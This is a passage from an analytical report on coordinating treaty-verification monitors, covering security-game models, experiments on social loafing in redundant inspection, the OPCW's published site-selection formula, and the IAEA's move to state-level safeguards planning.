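Gan and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this problem. If the monitors have already settled into an equilibrium that everyone can see, the coordinator can raise coverage from there without asking anyone for a ranking. In the first version of the example, coverage of each of the three sites would rise from 61.8% to 66.7%, and neither neighbour could gain by lying. The method requires that every site already gets some but not constant attention, and that each monitor's ranking stays the same however well the sites are covered. *Defense coordination in security games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2022) provides a rule for every combination of desirable properties that its proofs do not exclude.

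Voting on the budget by median partly solves the problem of exaggerated requests. If three states ask for 10, 12 and 20 visits to a site, the average is 14, and the third state can raise it to 24 by asking for 50. The median stays at 12 for any request above 12 from the third state. With several sites, the medians may not add up to the budget, so the rules that *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on add artificial votes and shift them until they do. These rules reward honesty if each state only wants a division close to the one it proposed. A state that cares about where the violator will go next may still have a reason to lie.

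A coordinator can also change the monitors' incentives. In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021), the coordinator promises to reimburse a defender for losses at particular targets, so that the defender can concentrate on others and patrols overlap less. Alternatively, the monitors can choose their own partners. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, 2021) shows how to compute stable groupings and finds that they are also efficient.

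States rarely hand over their satellites or inspectors, so a coordinator can often only recommend how to use them. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2025) uses the game of chicken to show how such recommendations can fail. In a monitoring version of the game, two partners each get 6 if both keep watch and 0 if neither does. If only one keeps watch, it gets 2 and the idle partner gets 7. A coordinator that treats the partners as a team with one goal would tell both to watch. Each partner could then get 7 instead of 6 by staying idle, but if both did so, they would each get 0.

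In Zhang's solution, a mediator gives each partner private instructions. Half the time it tells both to watch, and the rest of the time it tells only one of them, chosen at random. A partner told to watch knows there is a one-in-three chance that the other was told to stay idle, which is just enough to make disobeying unprofitable. Together the partners get 10.5 on average, compared with at most 9.3 if they chose independently. But this may not work in larger games. Gan and colleagues construct a game with three defenders and five targets in which no recommendation is efficient while also leaving everyone at least as well off as before and giving everyone a reason to follow it.

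### When independent checks pay

In these security games, a second monitor at the same site is a waste. But it can be useful if the first is captured, meaning that it secretly works for the violator. Gan and colleagues leave out defenders who want an attack to succeed, and note that including them may mean that not even an approximate equilibrium exists. The value of independent checks is easier to see with simple arithmetic.

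In the earlier example, two monitors each visit 20 of 100 sites. If they share a plan and one of them is captured, it can pass both lists to the violator, and detection falls from 40% to zero. Giving each monitor half the sites is no safer, because the violator can use a site in the captured monitor's half. If the monitors draw separately from all 100 sites and keep their lists secret, the honest one still has a 20% chance of finding the violation. Compared with a shared plan, drawing separately therefore lowers detection from 40% to 36% when both monitors are honest, but raises it from zero to 20% when one is captured.

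More generally, let each monitor visit a share p of the sites, up to half, and let k be the probability that one of them is captured. Independent draws give the higher average detection probability when

k > p / (1 + p).

With 20 visits each, this means a risk of capture above one in six. With five visits each, a risk of 5% is enough, because two short lists of sites seldom overlap. With 50 visits each, the risk would have to exceed one in three. The objection that independent monitors duplicate each other's work is therefore weak when inspections are few and becomes stronger when they cover many of the sites.

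The average chance of detection can mislead, however, because a violator that has captured a monitor probably knows that it has. If a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter the violator, independent monitors deter it even after one has been captured, while a shared plan deters it only if both monitors are honest. If deterrence requires a 38% chance, only the shared plan can deter the violator, and only if both monitors are honest.

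Free riding can also cancel the benefit of a second monitor, so independent monitors need a minimum workload as well as separate lists. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. If each of the two monitors relied on the other and cut its visits from 20 to 10, together they would find the violation 19% of the time, slightly less often than one monitor making 20 visits.

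If a monitor is biased towards making accusations, a second monitor could check only the sites that the first had flagged. With 20 visits a year to innocent sites and a 5% chance of misleading evidence at each, this would take an average of one extra visit a year. If the two monitors made their mistakes independently, it would cut the yearly chance of a false accusation from 64% to about 5%. However, if each recognises a real violation four times out of five, both will do so only 64% of the time. Two monitors that rely on the same intelligence tip may also make the same mistake.

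Requiring both monitors to agree also lets a captured monitor block true accusations, while allowing either to accuse alone lets a biased one make false accusations. A regime can reduce both risks by letting either monitor request another inspection but requiring both to support a formal accusation.

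## Laboratory experiments on shared monitoring

A second monitor adds nothing if both monitors rely on each other and halve their visits. Experiments can test how much people actually cut back. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when a person puts less effort into a task as part of a team than when doing it alone.

### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, all but one of them students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Each participant did two jobs by hand and also checked an automatic system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. A full check required opening two readings. The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes without an error, though participants believed it could fail. Some participants worked alone. The others believed the person behind the partition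 was checking the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average. Those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer, and the two members of a pair together covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, so Cymek and her co-authors concluded that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second person. With only 36 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. Two people who each checked as much as the solo participants, independently of each other, would have covered about 137, so on these averages loafing removed roughly half the benefit of a second person. The pairs' lead came mostly from the first few minutes. After that, people working alone began to check more, and people with partners slightly less.

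Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two more experiments of this kind and counted how many automation failures people found. Participants who shared the task and expected only a team result each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together found no more than one person working alone. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found that people check less when they share the task, unless they expect individual feedback.

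Whether a one-quarter loss from loafing matters depends on how much one monitor finds alone. The table assumes that two monitors search independently and that loafing makes each find a quarter less.

| One monitor alone | Two monitors, full effort | Two monitors, each finding a quarter less |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 20% | 36% | 28% |

A second monitor is useless only in the top row, where the first already finds nearly everything. This could be the case for the most sensitive nuclear material in declared plants, where the IAEA aims for at least that detection rate. It would not be the case for a monitor that visits 20 of 100 sites. Even if adding a second monitor led both to cut their visits to 15 each, together they would have a 28% chance of finding a single violation, compared with 20% for one monitor making all 20 visits.

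### Working after another inspector

Inspectors often work one after the other, and the second may see what the first has found. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this arrangement with a robot arm as the first inspector. Their 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and the students used a mouse to bring one small part into focus at a time. One group worked alone. The other received boards with defects already marked, supposedly by the robot but actually by a script. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark.

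Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, or 85%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, or 66%. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same share of it, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the students with a robot partner kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The result is based on only five defects per person, and the students may have learned to trust the robot after it marked defects perfectly for an hour. If the suggested explanation is right, regimes that measure monitoring effort in inspector days have a problem, because that measure would not show the drop in attention.

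The main contrary evidence comes from two experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Participants searched for the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms, and only one image in ten contained a target. In the first experiment, 60 participants either worked alone or believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, with neither able to see the other's results. The paired inspectors searched as long and as widely as people working alone, although only the joint result would count. One person working alone found 40% of the targets, so two working independently should find 64%. Pairs found slightly more, 71%. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

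In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw marks from a reliable partner, again scripted, who marked nothing in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while single inspectors found 36%. Second inspectors raised only 0.4 false alarms on average, which suggests that seeing a colleague's marks made them more cautious about adding their own.

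Cymek suspects that people loafed in the control room but not in the image search because the control-room participants had other jobs to do at the same time. She also reports an earlier multitasking experiment with Manzey in which second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. Another possible reason is that one careful check was enough to settle each diagnosis in the control room, so a second was wasted. In the image search, people working alone missed more than half the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find.

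Newer studies of people working with AI also give mixed results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) studied group work and concluded that whether AI makes people disengage depends on how they see and use it. Neither study repeats the circuit-board experiment, which still needs to be replicated with more defects and more participants.

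### When the best, the weakest or the total effort counts

Loafing experiments usually leave participants to guess how much their own effort matters. Economists can instead set this by rule in their experiments. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that free riding is greatest when only the largest contribution counts and least when only the smallest does. Their participants contributed in turn. Harrison and Hirshleifer had observed that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and suggested that one reason may be that contributions to real public goods do not always simply add up.

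The experiments strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules (largest, smallest and total). The results support giving each monitor its own region instead of pointing several monitors at the same site. They also fit the control room, where one full check by either partner counted for both.

Because the participants took turns, the results apply best to states that publish their contributions to a shared monitoring budget. They apply less well to intelligence services, since each can only guess what the others are doing.

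### Punishment, bonuses and inspection rates

Machine faults and hidden letters do not depend on how closely anyone is watching, but violations in a laboratory inspection game can.

In the small inspection game described earlier, a heavier penalty reduced inspections but not violations. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, designed an experiment to test it. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report two laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment led inspectors to check less often, as the theory predicts, but also led participants to commit fewer offences, which the theory does not predict.

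They attribute this to people reasoning only a few steps ahead. The equilibrium holds only if potential offenders foresee that inspectors will relax when penalties rise, and inspectors relax by exactly enough to keep offending as attractive as before. Someone who only notices that the fine has gone up will offend less. A treaty with heavy penalties may therefore deter more violations than the equilibrium suggests. The inspectors' response still points to a risk, because penalties that seem to be working give a regime a reason to cut inspections. A fixed commitment to inspect would prevent such cuts.

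Rewards for compliance should backfire, according to the theory. Suppose an employer pays a wage of 10 unless an inspection catches the employee shirking, and each inspection costs 4. If the employee shirks with probability s, an inspection saves the employer 10s on average, so the employer is indifferent when

10s = 4

and the employee shirks 40% of the time in equilibrium. Now add a fine of 6, which the employer keeps. An inspection then brings in 16s, and shirking falls to 25%. If the employer instead pays a bonus of 6 whenever an inspection finds the employee working, the condition becomes

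10s = 4 + 6(1 − s)

and shirking rises to 62.5%. The bonus makes it more expensive to inspect honest employees, so the employer needs more shirking before inspections are worth their cost.

*Inducing Good Behavior* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010) compared bonuses and fines in the laboratory. Fines deterred violations, as theory predicts, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that bonuses do serious harm, but little reason to replace fines with them. The result might change if rewards did not depend on an inspection, because they would no longer make inspecting more expensive.

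### What students can reveal about inspectorates

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. The control room experiment assigned partners at random, so differences in diligence between the groups are unlikely to explain the missing checks. Participants' own accounts were a poor guide to how much they checked, since people with partners did not report significantly less motivation than people working alone. This is a reason to log what each monitor checks instead of asking for assurances.

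The size of the effect is much less certain. Participants worked for about an hour, earned 15 or 20 euros or course credits, and had no professional reputation at stake. Professional inspectors have more to lose from a missed violation, so they might loaf less. But they also work for years, often without finding anything, and without an experimenter in the next room, so they might loaf more. Cymek thinks loafing may be stronger in the field because people there feel less observed. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, she calls the laboratory setting the main limitation and asks for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

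Evidence from professionals is inconclusive. Hospitals often have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Cymek's review of the research, some studies found that this slightly increased the number of cancers detected, others found no gain, and one found a gain that was outweighed by a high rate of false alarms. Those studies did not measure effort, so they cannot show whether loafing limited the gains. In interviews, health workers have said that double-checking medicine doses risks reducing individual responsibility and encouraging too much deference to senior colleagues. Similar deference could arise in a joint inspection team if one state supplied most of the expertise.

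These results may not apply directly to states. Governments set their monitoring effort through budgets and orders, and one that lets an ally do the work may have calculated that the risk is acceptable. Harrison and Hirshleifer's contribution game is closer to that decision than a search for the letter E, but its players did not have to answer to a parliament or fear a surprise attack. Rivalry may also reverse the effect. Cymek describes a document-checking experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. If governments react in the same way, allies who trust each other's inspectors would be more likely to cut back on monitoring than rivals who expect the other side to miss things.

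The monitoring experiments also had no violator who could exploit the loafing, because their failures and targets followed a script. But if a state knew that second inspectors only skimmed the sites their colleagues had cleared, it could move its weapons to one of those sites after the first inspection.

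## Chemical industry inspections: a published formula for choosing sites

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the problem of the 100 sites on a much larger scale. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015), a presentation by a member of the OPCW's verification staff, reports that for 2015 the organisation's members paid for 169 inspections at one type of chemical plant, to be chosen from 4,278 sites. The OPCW picks the sites by lottery and has published the formula that sets the odds, so anyone can work out how much weight it gives to the size of a state's industry, the risk at each site and the equal treatment of states.

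### Plants that could make weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. Thousands of plants, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", make none of these chemicals but have equipment that a state could adapt to make some of them. The treaty's rules for these plants, reprinted as *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, require each state to declare every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold for declaration is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. In both cases, sites can be inspected above 200 tonnes.

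Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site holds no Schedule 1 chemicals. They must give at least five days' notice, and they may stay longer than 24 hours only if the host agrees.

Member states set the number of inspections for each category of plant when they approve the annual budget. The OPCW (2025) reports how inspectors divided their time in 2024.

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector days | Days per inspection |
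|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

A visit to a Schedule 1 or 2 site took more than twice as many inspector days as a visit to one of the other facilities, but the other facilities are so numerous that they still used half of all inspector days. There were 200 inspections in 2024, fewer than the 241 in the 2015 budget. The plan for 2025 was also 200, with a return to 241 expected by 2026.

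In 2015 an average site had about a 4% chance of a visit. Under the deterrence condition set out earlier, that would deter only a state that stood to lose at least 24 times as much from detection as it could gain by cheating. A long violation is riskier, because the chance of at least one visit rises to about one in three over ten years. According to Arms Control Today's *Interview With OPCW Director-General Rogelio Pfirter*, Pfirter was worried in 2005 that effort at these plants was very low in proportion to their number.

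### From equal states to weighted sites

The Convention requires the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, to choose sites at random, weighted by three factors: a fair geographic spread, the information the Secretariat holds about each site, and proposals from member states. It doesn't fix the weights. It also required members to decide, in the third year after the treaty took effect, on what basis they could make proposals.

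Inspections of these plants began in 2000 under a rule meant to treat states equally. According to Gülay, the Secretariat first drew a state, with the same odds for each, and then drew a site within that state. A typical site in a state with 4 sites was therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as one in a state with 400.

From 2008 the Secretariat used a single draw in which each site's odds depended on how many sites its state had declared and how relevant the Secretariat considered them, so states with large industries could now expect more inspections. In 2010 the OPCW's Executive Council recognised the need to direct inspections towards the most relevant sites, and two ambassadors then led consultations on how to do it. They recommended a change that would not require states to declare anything more. The Director-General set out the new method in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General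 on a Methodology* (2011), and it took effect in January 2012.

The 2011 method changed which of a state's sites the inspectors would visit, but left the expected number of inspections in each state essentially unchanged. This was probably easier to accept than moving inspections from one country to another.

### The relevance score and the pools

The method starts by giving each site a relevance score, called A15. Gülay gives the formula as

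A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

with these factors:

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | their number |
| M | yearly production | 3 from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| G | main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | any plant making chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if there is one, otherwise 1 |
| A | time since the last inspection | years divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 |

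A site with one plant, 500 tonnes of output, the lowest product group and no earlier inspection scores 1. A site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes of output, the highest product group, a phosphorus chemical and no earlier inspection scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. If inspectors had visited the second site two years earlier, it would score 235. If they had not visited but it made 20,000 tonnes, it would score 392, because M, the factor for output, is no higher for the biggest producers than for the smallest. The OPCW doesn't explain this choice, but the reason may be that plants built for bulk production are harder to switch to other products.

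The Secretariat based the values of G on what its inspectors found on earlier visits. But the facts about each site, except the date of its last inspection, come from the state's own declaration. The OPCW warns that inaccurate declarations can send inspectors to irrelevant sites, and a state with something to hide could also under-report to lower a site's score.

The Secretariat then ranks each state's uninspected sites by score and splits them into thirds. The top thirds from all states form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D. Pool D receives a set share of each year's inspections, which was 5% up to 2011 and 20% in 2015. Of the remaining inspections, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. In 2015 this meant 34 repeat visits and 135 first visits, of which about 115 were in pool A, 13 in pool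 B and 7 in pool C. The three pools are of similar size, so an average site in pool A was about 17 times as likely to receive a visit as one in pool C.

The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence, which is why even pool C receives a few inspections.

The Secretariat divides each state's sites into thirds separately, so a site's pool is a poor guide to how it compares with sites in other states. A third of a state's plants go in pool A even if they all score low, and two-thirds go in pools B and C even if they all score high. The Secretariat rounds the top third to the nearest whole number and the middle third up, so if a state has only one uninspected site, that site goes in pool B.

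### Square roots and ceilings

Within each pool, every state receives geographic points according to

g = 1 + √n / 2

where n is the number of its sites in that pool. Suppose a pool contains three states with 4, 100 and 400 sites. They receive 2, 6 and 11 points, which makes 19 altogether. The table compares their shares of the points with two simpler rules.

| Sites in the pool | Share if all states had equal odds | Share of geographic points | Share if all sites had equal odds |
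|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 33% | 32% | 20% |
| 400 | 33% | 58% | 79% |

The largest state has 100 times as many sites as the smallest but only five and a half times as many points. The smallest state has 0.5 points per site and the largest has 0.0275, so on geography alone, a site in the smallest state is about 18 times as likely to be chosen. The square root by itself would make it ten times as likely, and the extra point that each state receives accounts for the rest.

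Half of the odds depend on geography and half on technical points, which are calculated with the same formula but use the sum of a state's A15 scores instead of its number of sites. A state's chance in each draw is the average of its geographic and technical shares. Its sites then split the geographic half equally and the technical half in proportion to their scores. If every site in the example scored 100, a site in the smallest state would be about 14 times as likely to be selected as one in the largest.

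The Convention also limits inspections per site and per state. No site may receive more than two of these inspections a year. The yearly limit for a state, which also counts Schedule 3 inspections, is three plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 4 sites can therefore receive at most three inspections, a state with 100 sites eight, and a state with 340 or more sites 20. A state with 1,000 sites never has to accept visits to more than 2% of them in a year. In the models, a limit of this kind can prevent deterrence however large the inspection budget is.

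The staff have little discretion in the draw itself. According to Gülay, they run simulations, correct errors in the data and freeze it before the Director-General runs the program that picks the sites. States can calculate their odds in advance but cannot predict the result.

Because the formula is public, a violator could work out that its best hiding place would be a low-scoring site in a large state. In 2022, four states each had between 50 and 350 sites in pool C. Even if a state with 350 pool C sites received all seven of the pool's inspections, each site would have only a 2% chance of being inspected. Low odds make some sense for these sites, since the score is meant to be low where a plant is least suited to making weapons, but the score can only reflect what the state has declared.

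### Why states' proposals stayed out

Neither the 2007 method nor the 2011 method uses the third factor in the Convention, proposals by states. The Director-General therefore introduced each as an interim measure, to last until the members agreed on a definitive method.

The members had argued over proposals for years. In February 2004 the United States hosted a workshop in The Hague on a plan it had put forward with Switzerland. American diplomats described the discussion in a cable, the US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), so the account comes from one of the plan's sponsors.

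Under the plan, each state could distribute 100 points among the world's inspectable sites however it liked, and the average of these allocations would help determine each site's chance of inspection. The Secretariat would also distribute 100 points, but could give no more than 5 to any site or 15 to any country. A further set of weights would reflect the number of sites in each country.

The workshop discussed the danger of collusion. Suppose five states agreed to put all their points on one country. If only ten states took part, that country would receive half of all nomination points. With 25 states it would receive a fifth, and with 100 only a twentieth. The plan therefore gave the nominations full weight only once at least 25 states had submitted them.

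A small state also had no clear way to make sensible nominations from around 4,000 sites. The Americans suggested simple rules. A state could copy the Secretariat's choices, give its points to the ten countries with the most sites, or give them to plants handling phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine in the five countries on its borders. Fifteen of the roughly 45 people at the workshop tried out a nomination form.

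Italy objected that the process could become political if states or the Secretariat could assign points against individual countries. Brazil insisted that any method respect the treaty's confidentiality rules. India asked why the plan chose a state before a site, and why the same factors, particularly geography, should count at both stages. Some delegates asked whether the Secretariat could adapt its existing relevance score, A14, to include states' views, while others disliked that score. Nobody claimed that the existing method met the treaty's requirements. The American diplomats blamed part of the earlier resistance on the mathematics, which was hard for the mostly non-technical diplomats in the audience to follow.

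The single draw adopted in 2007 removed the two-stage choice that India had questioned, but Italy's objection is harder to answer. A cap on collusion does not stop each state from exaggerating the threat from its own rivals, and models with several monitors suggest that states would have reason to do so. A rule that favoured neighbouring countries would let regional quarrels affect the odds of inspection.

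Leaving out proposals also has a drawback. A government may know something about a plant that the Secretariat does not, just as intelligence agencies have given the IAEA tips about secret nuclear sites. Under the current formula, it cannot use that knowledge to raise the plant's odds of selection even slightly. It can demand a challenge inspection, but that amounts to a public accusation, and the OPCW received no such request in 2024. Proposals would have given states a milder way to express suspicion.

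The members did not settle the matter in the time the treaty allowed, and in 2023 the Secretariat still described its method as interim. Informal consultations on chemical industry issues continued in early 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

### What the draw has produced

The members' guidelines call for inspections each year in at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the states with inspectable industrial sites. In 2022 there were 79 such states, and the inspection plan covered 42 of them, or 53%, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Reaching 60% would have required 48. The 2021 plan covered 44 states, or 56%, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022).

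These figures describe the draw, but during the pandemic inspectors carried out only 55 of 169 planned inspections in 2020 and 38 of 162 in 2021. For 2022 the OPCW budgeted 110 inspections but analysed a plan of 162, because it considered 110 too few to test the method well. Fewer inspections usually reach fewer states, so actual coverage in 2022 may have been below 53%.

Regions with few sites tended to receive more than their proportional share, as expected from the square roots. Asian states had 59% of the sites and 51% of the planned inspections, while Eastern European states had 4% of the sites and 8% of the inspections. Chance also made a large difference to individual states. Those with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive from two to nine inspections.

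The method directed inspections towards relevant sites. Sites with an A15 score of 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable sites but received 40% of the planned inspections, so they were more than twice as likely to be selected as the average site with a lower score. Their share was still below the 54% that the Secretariat had predicted in 2011.

Most of this targeting comes from the division into pools. The OPCW found that the score had little or no effect within a pool. In 2022, high-scoring sites made up 37% of pool A and received 42% of its inspections. Sites scoring below 10 were overrepresented by much more, making up 14% of the sites and receiving 25% of the inspections.

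The formula can produce this result when low-scoring sites are in small states. Suppose pool A contained only two states, one with 4 sites that each score 5 and one with 400 sites that each score 200. The small state would have 2 of the 13 geographic points and 3.2 of the 146 technical points, so it would receive 8.8% of the draws. Each of its sites would have a 2.2% chance in a given draw, compared with 0.23% for each site in the large state, so a site with one-fortieth of the score would be nearly ten times as likely to be drawn. The technical points do little to correct the imbalance, because they also depend on a square root.

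In the findings of the OPCW's report for 2022, the Secretariat states that the method selected relatively more sites of low relevance and relatively fewer of high relevance, but in the conclusions it states the opposite. Both statements also appear in the report for 2021, so this may be an uncorrected drafting error. The overall figures support the conclusions on high-relevance sites, since 40% is well above 22%, but the claim about low-relevance sites in the findings does hold within pool A.

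A bigger problem is that most states are running out of uninspected sites. By 2022 three-quarters of the 79 states had few or none left, and the Secretariat expected another 15 to reach that point within a few years, leaving only four or five with many. Five states could receive at most 100 inspections a year, because each has a maximum of 20. If there were 137 inspections, as in 2024, and 20% were reserved for repeat visits, the method would require about 110 first visits.

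The Secretariat would then have to make more repeat visits, and some states have already complained about how often inspectors return to the same plants. In 2019 the Secretariat changed the method to make quick returns less likely, and the number of repeat visits in the annual plan fell from 34 in 2020 to 16 in 2022. But more repeat visits may be the only way to keep covering half of the states, because most of them will have no new sites to inspect.

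## Nuclear safeguards: from fixed formulas to judgements about each state

The IAEA also began with a public formula. In 1971 the agency drew up INFCIRC/153, a model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 80 limits how much inspection a state must accept at each type of plant. Unlike the OPCW's lottery, it doesn't determine where inspectors go, so the IAEA has had to divide its effort by other means. The agency first used uniform rules for each type of plant and has since moved towards a separate plan for each state.

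### Ceilings on inspector days

Under the model agreement, plants with very little nuclear material have to accept only one routine inspection a year. For other plants, paragraph 80 sets a limit in inspector days. An inspector day gives one inspector up to eight hours' access.

| Type of plant | Most inspector days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
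| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the plant's stock of nuclear material or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger. It is measured in effective kilograms, which count material more heavily the closer it is to use in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 10 tonnes enriched to 20% count as 10,000 × 0.2² = 400 effective kilograms.

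A plutonium plant with E = 400 therefore has a ceiling of

30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600

inspector days a year. The agreement treats 300 inspector days as one person's working year, so two inspectors could work there full time. A plant with four times as much material would have a ceiling of 1,200 days, only twice as many. Spreading material over more plants has the opposite effect. Four plants with 100 effective kilograms each would have a combined ceiling of 1,800 days, because the minimum of 450 applies to each.

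According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), these limits are often much higher than the agency needs for certain types of plant. The budget is therefore likely to run out before inspectors reach them.

From the late 1980s, the IAEA set its actual inspection effort using the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often to visit each type of plant and how much to check. The rules depended on how quickly a state could turn the plant's material into a weapon. Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. They allowed three months if the material was in spent fuel, and a year if it needed further enrichment or time in a reactor. The target detection probability was 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the check.

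When inspection effort is calculated plant by plant, it goes mainly to states with large civil nuclear industries. Under paragraph 80, a country with 20 reactors and the plutonium plant above would have a combined ceiling of 1,600 inspector days, compared with 50 for a country with one reactor. The Safeguards Criteria had a similar effect, since more plants and more sensitive material meant more visits. Neither rule depended on how likely a country was to cheat, and neither helped much with secret plants like Iraq's, which had no declared material to count.

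### Listing the routes to a weapon

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began to assess each state as a whole. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, a second agreement under which a state gives the agency more information and lets inspectors into more places. Once a state has a protocol in force and the IAEA has found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. It reviews this conclusion every year. From 2001 it wrote individual plans, known as state-level approaches, for states with this conclusion and reduced some inspections at their declared plants.

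To write a plan, IAEA staff first list every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. The agency gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could

1. divert uranium from the conversion plant,
2. make it into targets at a secret workshop,
3. irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and
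4. extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant.

The staff then set an objective for detecting each step. A violator has to complete all four steps unnoticed, so even a moderate chance of detection at each step can make the overall chance much higher. If each step carried a 30% chance of detection, and these chances were independent, the state would be caught on 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of attempts.

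Next, the staff rank the objectives. An objective ranks higher if the state is technically able to follow the route, if the step involves material close to weapon use, if the IAEA can detect the step effectively, or if several routes depend on that step. Inspecting the research reactor, for instance, would be worth more if three routes ran through it than if only one did. The staff then choose measures for each objective, with alternatives where possible so that they can compare costs, and turn the chosen measures into an annual plan.

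Unlike the inspection models, the IAEA's analysis estimates only what a state could do, not what it might want to do. Two states with identical plants, skills and agreements would start with the same list of routes, even if one bordered a nuclear-armed enemy. The agency avoids ranking governments by how suspicious they seem, but it gives up information that the models use.

The IAEA's budget figures from 2014 show how effort was divided at that time. The last column is the average for one state.

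| States with agreements covering all their nuclear material | Number | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget | Budget share per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and broader conclusion, with an individual plan | 53 | 75% | about 50% | 0.9% |
| Protocol but no broader conclusion | 54 | 2% | 8% | 0.15% |
| No protocol | 55 | 2% | over 20% | about 0.4% |

The IAEA still put the most effort per state into the first group, but it put about 15 times as much effort per unit of material into the third. Some of this difference would exist under any method, because even a small state needs a file, an evaluation and some visits. The third group also included Iran, whose enrichment programme required unusually close inspection. The figures are therefore consistent with savings from individual plans, but they aren't enough to determine how large the savings were.

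### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

In September 2012, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked the Director General to explain the approach. The agency planned to extend it to many more states. The United States and several others supported this, but some countries with significant nuclear activities complained that the IAEA had not clearly defined how the approach would work or how it would stay within the agency's legal powers. Russia and other critics feared that separate plans for each state would let the IAEA discriminate between states and rely too heavily on intelligence from other governments.

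The IAEA's Director General replied in August 2013 with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*. The agency's governing board took note of the report, but members asked for more detail. After six technical meetings between January and July 2014, the agency published the much longer supplementary document.

On discrimination, the IAEA replied that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and would consider only six factors:

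- the type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national or regional system for accounting for nuclear material
- which inspection methods the IAEA can use there
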